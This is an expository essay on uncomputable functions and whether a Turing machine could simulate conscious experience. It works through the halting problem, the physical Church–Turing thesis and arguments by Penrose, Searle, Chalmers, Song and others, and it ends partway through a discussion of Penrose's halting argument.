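# Uncomputable functions and whether a Turing machine can simulate conscious experience

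## Computable functions, the halting problem and what it means to simulate a mind

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which functions a step-by-step procedure can calculate. It dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently gave exact definitions of such a procedure and proved that no such procedure can solve certain well-defined problems. Philosophers, mathematicians and physicists have argued ever since about whether those limits are relevant to minds. Some argue that because no computer can calculate certain functions, computers may also be unable to simulate conscious experience, or the physics in the brain that produces it. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known defender of a claim like this, which he makes in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Others accept the mathematics but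 think the question about a conscious machine is whether computation could produce experience at all, and that the halting problem has no bearing on this.

### Turing machines and computable functions

"Computer" was once the job title of people who worked through long calculations by fixed rules, and Turing designed his machine as an idealised version of such a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the conditions on the kind of rule-following he had in mind. The instructions are exact and finite in number, and they lead to the result in finitely many steps. A person could carry them out with only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity.

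A Turing machine has a tape of squares, as long as the job requires, and a head that looks at one square at a time. It is always in one of finitely many internal states, and a finite table of rules fixes what it does next. Here is a machine that works out whether a number is even. The user writes the number as a row of 1s (three is 111) and starts the machine at the left end, in a state named EVEN. The table has four rules:

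- In state EVEN, on a 1: erase it, move right, switch to ODD.
- In state ODD, on a 1: erase it, move right, switch to EVEN.
- In state EVEN, on a blank square: write 1 and stop.
- In state ODD, on a blank square: write 0 and stop.

On 111 the machine goes to ODD, then EVEN, then ODD, reaches a blank and writes 0, for "not even". On a row of *n* 1s it stops after *n* + 1 steps with the right answer. So the function that is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones is computable, which means that a single Turing machine gives the right value for every input after finitely many steps.

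A rule table is a finite piece of text, so it is easy to turn into a number. Turing used this to describe a universal machine, which takes the number of any other machine, plus an input, and does whatever that machine would do with that input. Because every program has a number, a program can take any program's number as input, including its own.

Numbering the programs also gives an easy proof that uncomputable functions exist, because it puts all programs in a list. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers are too numerous for any such list, and each real number gives a function whose value at *n* is the number's *n*th digit. There are therefore more functions than programs, so some functions cannot be computed. This argument does not produce an interesting example of an uncomputable function, but the halting function is one.

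### The halting function

Some programs stop and some run forever. The function h(p, x) is 1 if program number p eventually stops when given input x, and 0 if it never does. It has a definite value for every pair of numbers, so it is well defined.

If program p stops on input x, we can compute h by running p until it stops and then returning 1. But if p is still running after a billion steps, it might be about to finish or might go on forever, and no amount of waiting can show that it will never stop. A program for h would need another way to recognise the cases that never end. A short proof shows that no such program exists.

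1. Suppose that some program H does compute h. Given any p and x, H stops and gives the correct value, 1 or 0.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given a number p, D first runs H on the pair (p, p), to find out whether program p stops when its input is its own number. If H gives 1, D enters an endless loop. If H gives 0, D stops at once.
3. D is a program, so it has a number. Call it d, and run D on the input d.
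4. If D stops on d, then h(d, d) = 1, so H gives 1, and D was built to loop in that case. So D does not stop. But if D does not stop on d, then h(d, d) = 0, so H gives 0, and D stops.
5. Both cases are contradictory. Given H, anyone could write D in a few lines, so the fault has to be in the assumption that H exists.

This proof also uses Cantor's diagonal argument. In a grid with a row for each program and a column for each input, each cell holds 1 if the program stops on that input and 0 if it runs forever. D does the opposite of each diagonal entry, so its behaviour cannot match any row, including its own. Martin Davis formulated the halting problem in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although people usually credit it to Turing. Turing's 1936 paper contains closely related problems.

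The theorem rules out only a single procedure that correctly decides whether any given program halts on any given input. For a particular program p and input x, the answer is either 1 or 0, so either a program that always prints 1 or one that always prints 0 gives the correct answer, even if nobody knows which. Similarly, every function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a program can store the list of answers. Existing software can also prove that many ordinary programs will halt.

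A universal Turing machine can carry out any program step by step, even though no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Turing machines are the standard example of a system whose behavior can be reproduced even though no algorithm can answer every question about what it will do.

Suppose a brain works like a program with unlimited memory. There might then be no general method for telling whether any given brain of this kind will ever think of the number seventeen. A computer could still simulate the brain step by step, and if the brain ever thought of seventeen, the simulation would eventually reach that thought. So the step from "the halting function is uncomputable" to "no computer can simulate a brain" needs another premise, roughly that how a brain changes from one moment to the next depends on the values of some uncomputable function. The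 halting theorem gives no reason to believe or disbelieve that premise.

### Computing a real number, and what an oracle would add

Physics describes voltages and chemical concentrations with real numbers. Most real numbers have decimal expansions that never end, so no machine could finish printing them. A real number is computable if a single program can take any whole number *n* and stop with a fraction within 1/10ⁿ of the real number. Turing's definition, in which a machine generates the digits one after another, gives the same set of computable numbers. All fractions are computable, and so are π and e.

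The idea extends to a quantity that depends on other quantities, such as the voltage across a cell membrane a millisecond from now, which depends on the present voltages. The program takes approximate inputs, reads more digits of them if needed, and returns the output to the requested precision.

We can use the halting function to define an uncomputable real number. If we list all the pairs (p, x) in some fixed order, we can define K as the decimal whose *n*th digit is the value of h for the *n*th pair, so that K looks something like 0.10110… A program that could compute K to any requested precision would also compute every value of h, but no such program exists.

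A program can approximate K by starting with 0.00000… and running all the programs in rotation, a few steps each, changing the corresponding 0 to a 1 whenever one stops. The resulting numbers climb towards K and eventually come as close to it as we like. But no program can calculate how close they are at any given stage, because a digit that is still 0 may change later or never. A procedure can therefore converge on a number without computing it, because computing it also requires a guaranteed limit on the error.

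Turing also described oracle machines, which are Turing machines that can obtain values of some uncomputable function in one step. He did not explain how the oracle works, because the purpose is to study what would follow from having one. A program with an oracle for h can decide whether any ordinary program halts, but it cannot decide this for all programs that use the oracle, because the construction of D can be repeated with the oracle built in. Penrose (1996), replying to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, notes that diagonal arguments of this kind carry over to oracle machines quite easily. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that going a step beyond Turing machines would free the mind from such limits altogether, since oracle machines have their own unsolvable halting problem.

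A hypercomputer is a device, real or imagined, that can produce the values of an uncomputable function. One imaginary example is a Turing machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find h(p, x), it writes 0 on a special square and then simulates program p on x. If p stops, the machine goes back and changes the 0 to a 1. After two moments, the square holds the correct value. This does not contradict the proof above, which applies only to ordinary Turing machines. Hypercomputers are logically possible, although the laws of physics may rule them out.

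### Two theses with nearly the same name

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by following rules with pencil and paper. It links an informal idea to an exact one, and Turing thought its status was "something between a theorem and a definition". The evidence for it is good. Church's definition of calculability was very different from Turing's, and several other logicians later produced their own, but all these definitions cover exactly the same functions.

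The physical Church–Turing thesis is the separate claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each put forward a version of it in 1985. Deutsch noticed that the thesis fails if an ordinary Turing machine has to simulate every process perfectly, because the possible states of a classical system form a continuum and a Turing machine moves in discrete steps. The usual version today is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy, which is also the standard used to define a computable real number.

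Evidence for the first thesis does not support the second, because Church, Turing and the rest agreed only about what people can do by rote, not about what rocks, weather or neurons do. The logician Robin Gandy, among the first to separate the two claims clearly, pointed out that some machines obeying Newton's mechanics would violate the machine version of the thesis, because Newton's laws allow rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. So a world could easily have human computers just like ours and physical processes that no Turing machine could simulate. Whether our world is like that is an empirical question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as open. Its entry recommends avoiding the name "physical Church–Turing thesis" because the claim is so far from anything Church or Turing defended, but the name remains in use. An earlier version of the entry criticizes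 misunderstandings of the original thesis, particularly in the philosophy of mind.

The argument about minds depends on the second thesis. The first thesis applies to a bookkeeper adding a column of figures, while the second applies to the bookkeeper's brain as a physical system. One can consistently accept the first and deny the second.

### What would count as simulating a mind

The philosopher John Searle thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of defining consciousness. In *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1995), he uses the word for the states of sentience and awareness that begin when someone wakes from dreamless sleep and last until that person falls asleep again or otherwise becomes unconscious. He also counts dreams. Each such state has its own feel. The felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain hurts, are called qualia. Searle dislikes the term because it suggests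 that one could set aside the feel of an experience and study the rest of consciousness, and he thinks nothing would be left. He has a point, but the term is useful here because the two sides disagree about whether a computer would have qualia.

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for conscious experience, whatever the hardware. Aaronson's *Can computers become conscious?* describes a thought experiment that leads people to this view, in which a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. No single replacement seems likely to end your consciousness, so a functionalist concludes that it never ends. Others reply that the thought experiment assumes what it needs to show, which is that doing "the same job" includes everything that matters for experience. And if a neuron's job involved an uncomputable process,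 an ordinary computer chip could not do it.

"Simulate" covers at least three things in these discussions, and it helps to keep them apart.

Behavioural simulation reproduces a mind's outputs. If a computer answered every question exactly as you would, it would be a behavioural simulation of you, whatever was going on inside it.

Dynamical simulation reproduces the step-by-step changes inside the mind or brain, which requires more than producing the same outputs. For example, a machine that crosses off 1s two at a time and checks what remains always gives the same answer as the even-number machine above, but through different steps. A dynamical simulation of a brain might track the voltage of every neuron from one millisecond to the next, to within some stated error. People disagree about how fine the detail has to be.

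A machine experientially simulates a mind if it has the same experience as that mind. If the mind is in pain, for example, the machine feels pain too. "Simulation" is a slightly odd word for this, since a system that is in pain is not imitating anything.

A theorem about Turing machines can bear directly on the first two, because they concern outputs and changes of state, which can be written as functions that a program may or may not be able to compute. A conclusion about the third also requires a claim about how experience depends on computation or on physics, and no theorem of computability theory supplies one. Searle, for example, accepts that computers can simulate the brain, just as they simulate the weather or the flow of money in an economy. He denies that the simulation would therefore have mental states, any more than a simulated explosion would blow something up.

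### Penrose's four options

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose sorted opinion about computers and awareness into four positions, labelled with letters that people have since used. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995), a review of the book, repeats the list. The last column below places the philosopher Daniel Dennett based on Searle's essay, in which Searle presents him as a defender of the view that the mind is a computer program.

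| Option | Can a computer imitate a conscious being? | Would the computation produce awareness? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: computation suffices for awareness | Yes | Yes | Dennett |
| B: computation can imitate awareness without producing it | Yes | No | Searle |
| C: computation cannot even imitate awareness | No | No | Penrose |
| D: science cannot explain awareness | Left open | Left open | Chalmers, who combines it with A |

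Under option C, Penrose holds that uncomputable physics is needed even to simulate what a conscious being does, not just to produce its inner experience. The London Review of Books, reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, concluded from this that no computer, even in theory, could reproduce the input-output relations of a human brain. So C denies behavioural simulation as well as the other two kinds. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose grants that a computer could do much of what the brain does, and places consciousness within physics, though beyond the physics known so far. Penrose (1990) had already argued that the laws of nature might have room for an uncomputable process, most likely where present theory has an important gap.

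Chalmers points out that option D does not really belong in the same list as the other three, because they are about what brings awareness about and D is about what would explain it. One can believe that a brain produces awareness while doubting that any description of the brain explains why. He proposes replacing the four options with three questions about what it takes to simulate our physical action, to evoke conscious awareness, and to explain that awareness. Each question has three possible answers: computation is enough, physics is enough but has to include something beyond computation, or not even physics is enough. That makes twenty-seven positions, most of which nobody holds. Chalmers's own position is that the right computation both produces human-like behaviour and evokes consciousness, but neither a computational nor a physical account explains consciousness.

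Penrose was only partly persuaded. He answered that these distinctions matter more to philosophers than to scientists, who go by what they can observe externally. If a machine reproduced every outward effect of consciousness, a scientist would begin to suspect that it was conscious, which makes B an uncomfortable position. But the argument shows little more than that. Behaviour is some evidence of consciousness, but Searle's claim is precisely that the behaviour can occur without what normally causes it.

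Uncomputable functions matter to C but not to the dispute between A and B. A proof that every process in the brain is computable would refute C but leave that dispute unresolved. The list has no obvious place for the view that everything we do is computable but experience itself is not. Someone who held this view would answer Chalmers's first two questions as Searle does, saying that computation is enough for behaviour but that awareness needs something more. Their reason, however, would be one that Searle never offers.

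## The view that experience may be an uncomputable function

Nobody has shown that a computer could in principle do whatever a mind does, though people who expect to upload minds or build conscious ones often assume it. Uncomputable functions exist, and if experience, or whatever produces it in the brain, depends on one of them, then no amount of speed or memory will let a Turing machine simulate it.

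The careful version of this objection claims only that we don't know whether experience is computable. Someone who holds it can accept that engineers might design a computable kind of consciousness, perhaps a very alien one, while doubting that the kind evolution gave us is computable. The premise that we don't know is correct. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, describes the Turing-computability of the brain as an open question, both empirically and theoretically. It also gives the mainstream view that standard numerical methods could in principle simulate a brain.

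Not knowing whether experience is computable is compatible with almost any degree of confidence that it is. Nobody has proved that digestion is computable either, but few people doubt that a computer could simulate it. To seriously doubt that experience is computable, we need some reason to think that experience in particular is likely to be uncomputable. One popular reason is that uncomputable functions vastly outnumber computable ones.

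### The counting argument

Cantor's result that there are more functions than programs can also be stated in terms of probability. Tossing a fair coin for each whole number, to decide between 0 and 1, produces a random function. The chance that this function matches a given program's answers on the first ten inputs is 1 in 1,024. On the first hundred inputs it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and the chance that they match on every input is zero. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be put in a list, so the chances of matching each one can be added up, and the total is still zero. Such a function is therefore uncomputable with probability 1.

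Computable functions are a vanishingly small minority of all functions. It can then seem strangely lucky for experience to be computable, since it is a process that evolved by natural selection and that we happen to care about. If it were computable, one might suspect that someone had designed the universe for our convenience.

The mathematics is correct, but the same reasoning also applies to the function that gives 1 if Mars is above the horizon at Greenwich at noon on day *n* and 0 if it isn't. This is also a function from whole numbers to 0s and 1s, so by that reasoning it would almost certainly be uncomputable, yet astronomers compute it for centuries ahead.

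The counting argument wrongly assumes that experience is a function drawn at random. The planets follow a short law, whereas a random function follows no law, and its first million values give no information about the next one. In any fixed language the finite descriptions form a list, just as the programs do, so the same calculation shows that a random function has zero chance of having a finite description. The halting function has a one-line description, so if experience were a random draw, it would almost certainly not be the halting function or any other function that a mathematician or physicist could write down. The argument therefore doesn't help Penrose, who is looking for a new law of physics, because it implies that there is no law to find.

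The appeal to luck fails for a similar reason. A computable brain would be surprising only if most natural processes were uncomputable. If the rest of chemistry is computable, an uncomputable brain would be the exception.

### Which function?

The claim that experience is an uncomputable function leaves open which function is meant. A function needs inputs and outputs, and there are at least three ways to choose them for a mind.

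- The *behaviour function* takes everything that has reached a person's senses so far and gives what the person does next.
- The *transition function* takes the physical state of the brain, plus any incoming signals, and gives its state a moment later.
- The *experience function* takes a physical state and gives the experience that goes with it, if there is one.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by the level at which they apply. They put "beyond Turing computability" at the level of inputs and outputs. On their account, someone who makes this objection must believe that consciousness requires some problem-solving ability that digital systems lack, which is a claim about the behaviour function. They warn that people often confuse which function a system computes with how it computes it.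 For example, the equivalence of Church's and Turing's definitions concerns only which functions are computable.

If the transition function is computable, then so is the behaviour function, since a program can compute the brain's states in order and read off the signals to the muscles. The reverse doesn't hold, because a brain might contain an uncomputable process that never affects what the person does.

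A dynamical simulation of the brain has to compute only the transition function, which gives each state of the brain from the one before. Similarly, a weather program can simulate a storm correctly without calculating how the storm feels to a sailor.

That loop does not use the experience function. If the function is uncomputable, no single program can correctly describe the accompanying experience for every brain state, which would seriously limit what neuroscience could automate. The brain simulation would still run exactly as before, and whether it had any experience would depend on whether functionalism is true. A functionalist can consistently hold that no program could work out in general which experience belongs to which computation, because a brain can have an experience without computing which experience it is.

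One way around this is to suppose that experience acts on matter, so that how a pain feels helps determine which neurons fire, in addition to the physics we know. The transition function would then depend on experience, and might be uncomputable because the experience function is. But this is a claim about how brains physically change, so it needs evidence about brains.

It is also unclear whether computability theory applies to the experience function. The theory covers functions whose inputs and outputs can be written in symbols. A brain state can be written this way to some finite precision, but the taste of chocolate may not be. If no string of symbols captures that taste, there is no correct output for a program to produce, and the term "uncomputable" does not apply.

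In *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience*, Garrido-Merchán (2024) starts from the fact that a Turing machine can run any algorithm. He argues that consciousness is not an algorithm, because it is an observer's awareness of mental states, and concludes that no Turing machine can run it and that it is therefore uncomputable. This doesn't follow, because computers can simulate things that aren't algorithms, such as thunderstorms. He also denies that awareness is a function from inputs to outputs. If he is right, awareness can't be an uncomputable function, because it isn't a function at all. He can still rely on Searle's claim that running a program doesn't produce experience, but the existence of uncomputable functions doesn't support that claim.

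### Running a program and deciding things about it

Rice's theorem, which the logician H. G. Rice published in 1953, can seem to show that consciousness is uncomputable. The theorem generalises the halting problem to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided that the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For any such property, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

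No program can always tell whether another program computes squares, meaning that it returns *n*² for every *n*. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program p stops on input x. We would write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs p on x, and returns *n*² if that run finishes. This new program computes squares if p stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

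There is no general way to tell whether a program computes squares, just as there is none to tell whether a program halts, but programs that compute squares are easy to write and a computer can run them. Similarly, it could be impossible to decide in general which programs are conscious even if some conscious programs ran normally. The undecidability of consciousness would therefore not show that no program is conscious.

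Rice's theorem doesn't apply to consciousness, at least on functionalist assumptions. Hertel (2025), in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, compares two machines that output yes for every input. One does so immediately, while the other first runs the shortest possible conscious computation. Their outputs are identical, but only the second is conscious, so consciousness doesn't depend only on inputs and outputs.

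The trick with the squaring program doesn't work here either. We could write a program that runs p on x and, if p halts, runs a second program that we know is conscious. But if a detector found consciousness, we couldn't tell whether p had halted or was itself conscious while running forever.

Hertel instead adapts the proof of the halting theorem directly. Suppose an infallible detector takes a program and an input and determines whether the program is conscious at any point when run on that input. Suppose also that the detector itself is never conscious. A new program can then use the detector as D used H in the halting proof. It takes any program's text and uses the detector to check whether that program would be conscious when run on its own text. If the detector outputs yes, the new program stops, and if it outputs no, the new program runs the shortest conscious computation. When run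 on its own text, the new program is therefore conscious exactly when the detector outputs no. This contradicts the assumption that the detector is infallible, so an infallible detector that is never conscious cannot exist.

The proof requires an unconscious detector because a conscious one would make the whole program conscious just by running inside it, so a "yes" answer would be correct. Hertel conjectures that conscious detectors are impossible too, but does not prove it. He shows that a detector can determine whether a program becomes conscious within its first *n* steps, provided that consciousness obeys physical laws and that a simulation can report when those laws come into play. This is a generous assumption, since anyone who could build such a simulation would already know what consciousness physically is. The detector would simulate the program in full, so it would be conscious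 whenever the program was. Hertel also proves that an unconscious detector cannot answer the same question in slightly fewer than *n* steps.

Hertel derives these results from a very loose definition of experience. He defines consciousness as the software-like medium in which qualia occur. He assumes that it is either present or absent, that only some computations produce it, and that a simulation of a conscious computation is always conscious. The last assumption is the weakest, and Searle would reject it. It also means the theorem can't support doubts that experience can be simulated, since Hertel starts by assuming that programs can be conscious.

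The proof also isn't specific to consciousness. Hertel remarks that if certain computations made the ghost of Napoleon appear, the same argument would show that any infallible detector of those computations must itself be able to summon the ghost.

### Surprise and the knowledge argument

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, who knows every physical fact but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a red apple, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. Sóstai (2024), in *Modelling Qualia with Physical Computers*, uses the halting problem to explain what happens to Mary without giving up physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. He assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, so he is trying to explain qualia within a computable world.

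In Sóstai's model, an image from a camera passes through a filter before it reaches an agent. The agent does not know the filter's program and has to guess what it will do. The agent can never determine from a finite number of past images which program the filter is running, and if the filter can be any program, no general method will predict its output. When the agent receives the filtered image, it learns something it could not have worked out beforehand. Sóstai suggests identifying this moment with the appearance of a quale.

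One of his examples is a filter that turns the image green if a randomly chosen program halts and red if it doesn't. No Turing machine could run this filter, because determining when to turn the image red would require solving the halting problem. This conflicts with his own premise, but the conflict doesn't arise in the version with a time limit, which is the one he thinks applies to physical agents.

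That version uses another diagonal argument. Suppose a program could predict, within *t* steps, the yes-or-no answer of every decision-maker that also has *t* steps. Someone could then build a decision-maker that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, all within *t* steps. So a general predictor must take longer than *t* steps, and although it can still get the right answer, it does so only after the decision has been made.

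The weakest premise is that a quale is an unpredictable input. On your second look at the apple, you know which colour to expect, and it still looks red. Lottery numbers are unpredictable, but nobody thinks that this is what gives them a feel. Mary's problem doesn't seem to be prediction either. She could be quite sure that the apple would be red, and even know which neurons would fire when she saw it, without knowing what red looks like. Even if Sóstai is right about qualia, everything in his model is computable, including the surprise, so his argument supports the view that a computer could simulate Mary.

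### Song's quantum argument

The physicist Daegene Song tried to prove that some conscious activity is uncomputable. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that all conscious activity is computation, so *Non-Computability of Consciousness* (Song, 2007) does not claim that all conscious activity is quantum mechanical, or that all of it is uncomputable.

His example uses one qubit, the simplest quantum system. We can picture its state as an arrow from the centre of a sphere to the surface. A second arrow represents the observable, which is the quantity an observer chooses to measure. The average result depends only on the angle between the two arrows.

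Quantum theory can describe change in this system in two ways. In the Schrödinger picture, the state rotates and the observable stays fixed. In the Heisenberg picture, the state stays fixed and the observable rotates by the same amount in the opposite direction. The angle between their arrows is the same in both pictures, so both predict the same measurements.

Song then identifies the observable with the observer's conscious state. When the observer watches the qubit, the two pictures agree. But an observer can also be aware of their own conscious state, which Song represents by using one arrow as both the thing observed and the observable. If this arrow starts out pointing straight up, at (0, 0, 1), and is rotated by an angle δ, the Schrödinger picture moves it to (sin δ, 0, cos δ) and the Heisenberg picture moves it to (−sin δ, 0, cos δ). When δ is 90 degrees, these two arrows point in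 opposite directions. A computer carrying out the rotation would halt with two conflicting results, which Song takes to show that this act of self-awareness is uncomputable.

The key step is comparing the two rotated arrows, but quantum theory gives no reason to expect them to match. The tutorial *A Rosetta Stone for Quantum Mechanics with an Introduction to Quantum Computation* counts two models as equivalent if they predict the same measurement results. The two pictures meet that standard, because both give an average result of cos δ at any angle δ, which is 0 at 90 degrees. Song replies that no measurement is needed, because the observer already experiences the change directly. So the contradiction depends on the idea that people directly experience which way an arrow in the mathematics points.

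Identifying the observable with a state of mind is even harder to defend. Song argues that observables must be reference frames in thought because, unlike the reference frames of classical physics, they belong to an abstract space of complex numbers. But the state of the qubit belongs to that space too, and he treats the qubit as an ordinary physical object. In a laboratory, the orientation of a magnet can determine which observable is measured, even when nobody is present.

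Even if we grant all of this, it doesn't show uncomputability. An uncomputable function still has just one correct value for each input, whereas Song has two conflicting values for one input, both easy to calculate. Such a contradiction usually suggests that something is wrong with the model. He also describes his machine as computable on every input except its own description, but a program could store the answer for that one input.

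Song's own work points in this direction. In *Unsolvability of the Halting Problem in Quantum Dynamics*, an earlier paper on the two pictures, he argued that the Heisenberg picture alone gives the correct description and avoids the inconsistency. If so, there is no second result to contradict it. *Quantum Measurement and Observable Universe* (2015) repeats the claim that neither classical nor quantum computers could compute consciousness, but recommends resolving the contradiction by no longer treating the observer as separate from the object, which amounts to giving up one of the assumptions that produced it.

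### Integration without loss

*Is Consciousness Computable?* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2014) makes a much better argument, with a precise definition and a correct theorem. It starts from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it combines information into a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. The paper compares a person with a device in a candle factory that can recognise a million smells. The device looks up each smell separately, so deleting its record of chocolate would leave the other records untouched. When a person smells chocolate, the effects spread through her other memories, so a surgeon could not remove that experience without changing the others.

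Maguire and colleagues add that this mixing must not destroy information, or memories would decay a little each time someone recalled them. They compare it to a well-compressed file, in which you cannot find and change the first word of the document without redoing the compression.

To make this exact they use C(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints a string *x*. A million 0s have a short program, while a million coin tosses almost always need one about a million bits long. C(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it has *y* to work from. Let *m* be the function that turns a stimulus together with an existing brain state, written as a single string *z*, into the new brain state *m*(*z*). It has to be lossless, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. They call *m* integrating if, for any two different inputs *z* and *z′*,

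C(*m*(*z′*) | *m*(*z*)) ≥ C(*m*(*z′*)) − C(*z′* | *z*).

If *z* and *z′* differ in only one detail, the last term is tiny. The definition then requires that knowing one of the resulting brain states be almost no help in describing the other. For example, changing chocolate to lavender would mean rebuilding Amy's brain state from scratch.

The theorem is that no integrating function is computable. Suppose an integrating function *m* were computable. Let *z* be a long random string, and let *z′* be the same string with its first bit flipped. A short program could then compute *m*(*z′*) from *m*(*z*). It would try every string until it found one that *m* maps to *m*(*z*), which must be *z* because *m* is lossless. It would then flip the first bit and apply *m* again. The program's length doesn't depend on the length of *z*, but the definition of an integrating function requires a program about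 as long as *z*, so *m* cannot be computable.

Unlike Song's argument, this one is about the transition function, and if real brains fitted the definition, no Turing machine could simulate them. But the definition is very strict. The search in the proof may take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts for a 1,000-bit string, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computable process can therefore mix information so thoroughly that nobody will untangle it in practice. Ordinary encryption does something like this without losing any information. The difficulty facing Amy's surgeon suggests that her memories are mixed at least that well, but it gives no reason to think the surgeon would still fail with unlimited time.

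The requirement that memory be lossless is also doubtful, because people forget things and recalling a memory can alter it. Maguire and colleagues say only that memory must be *vastly* lossless, but their proof requires it to be completely lossless. If the brain loses even a little information, the search may find several inputs that lead to the same brain state, with no way to tell which was the real one, and the proof fails.

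Maguire and colleagues conclude only that if a completely unified consciousness exists, no computation can model it. They note that Amy's brain is a physical system, so any change in it that loses no information should in theory be reversible, and that denying this seems to bring in a kind of magic. One could avoid this problem by denying that consciousness is unified at all, as Dennett does. They instead suggest that the irreversibility is relative to an observer. On this reading, we call a system conscious when our best efforts to break it down into independent parts fail, and those efforts can fail because of our own limits. Amy's brain might therefore be entirely computable.

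### An argument from certainty

Another attempted proof relies on what conscious beings can know about themselves. Reason (2016), reworking an argument by Caplain, defines self-certainty as the ability of at least some conscious beings to verify with certainty that they are conscious. Reason then supposes that a malicious demon, like the one Descartes imagined deceiving him, could have tampered with the internal states of a computing machine. Any check the machine made on itself would depend on those states.

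But a person's check on their own consciousness seems to depend on the state of their brain, and a demon could tamper with that too. If people are certain simply because they have the experience, without any check, a conscious machine might be certain as well. The argument therefore works only if people can know something in a way that no mechanism could, and Penrose makes a claim of that kind about mathematics.

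## The view that human understanding exceeds every algorithm

Penrose's case for option C, that no computer could even imitate a conscious being, rests on his claim that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no algorithm they might be following could establish. His argument combines a short proof about computations with the belief that people can go one step further than any machine to which the proof applies. Logicians accept the proof. Most people who have written about the wider argument think it fails, but they disagree about where.

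### Turing's mathematical objection, and Lucas

The argument predates Penrose's work. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, listed it among nine objections to the idea that machines could think, and called it the mathematical objection. Any machine that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some wrongly or never answer them, however long it has, while people supposedly have no such limit. The questions it fails on can include ones about how a machine of a certain design will behave.

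Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He admitted that people feel superior when they know a machine's answer must be wrong, but said that they often give wrong answers themselves. He also thought that outwitting one machine was a small victory, since another machine might be cleverer than the person who outwitted the first. He had already said in a 1947 lecture that if we expect a machine to be infallible, "it cannot also be intelligent".

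The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961) revived the objection in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, using a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough that a program can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. If F proved G(F), it could also prove that this proof exists. That would amount to proving that G(F) is false, so F would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

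According to Lucas, every machine is a formal system in physical form. Any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic therefore has a formula that it cannot produce as true but that we can see is true. He concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas thought he could answer Turing's point about cleverer machines because, he wrote, "the mind always has the last word". He doesn't have to beat all machines at once, because anyone who says the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and Lucas can then find a formula that this machine cannot prove. If they add the formula to the machine, there is another formula that the improved machine cannot prove.

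In a retrospective, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), he asked why he hadn't used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He answered that Gödel's theorem also raises the question of whether the unprovable formula is true.

### Penrose's halting argument

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind*, and *Shadows of the Mind* has a version that uses Turing's theorem. This version relies on the fact that mathematicians can sometimes prove that a computation will never stop. A program that looks for the smallest whole number that is not the sum of three squares will stop at 7. The same search with four squares will go on forever, because every whole number is the sum of four squares, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770.

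Suppose one procedure, A, contained every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops.

1. List all the computations that start from a single number, and write C_q(n) for computation number q running on the number n.
2. Given q and n, the procedure A(q, n) stops only if C_q(n) never stops. This is what it means for A to be sound. A may run forever without reaching a verdict, but if it stops, its verdict is correct.
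3. Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on one number, so it is somewhere in the list. If it is computation number k, then A(n, n) = C_k(n) for every n.
4. Set n = k. Then A(k, k) = C_k(k), so A's attempt to show that C_k(k) never stops is the very same computation as C_k(k).
5. If this computation stopped, A would have stopped on (k, k), and since A is sound, C_k(k) would never stop. That is a contradiction, so the computation never stops.
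6. Therefore C_k(k) never stops, and A will never establish this, because A(k, k) never stops either. But we have just established it.

A was supposed to contain all our methods, but we seem to have used one that it lacks. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to discover mathematical truths.

A has to meet a much weaker requirement than the program H in the halting proof. It only has to recognise some of the computations that never stop, and it need not give an answer for the rest.

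The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found several technical errors in the book's treatment of Gödel's theorems, but accepted this proof and did not think the errors undermined Penrose's case. He also thought it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but reported that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

### Knowing that a procedure is sound

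Step 5 assumes that A is sound. If A made mistakes, C_k(k) might stop. So we have proved only that if A is sound, then C_k(k) never stops.

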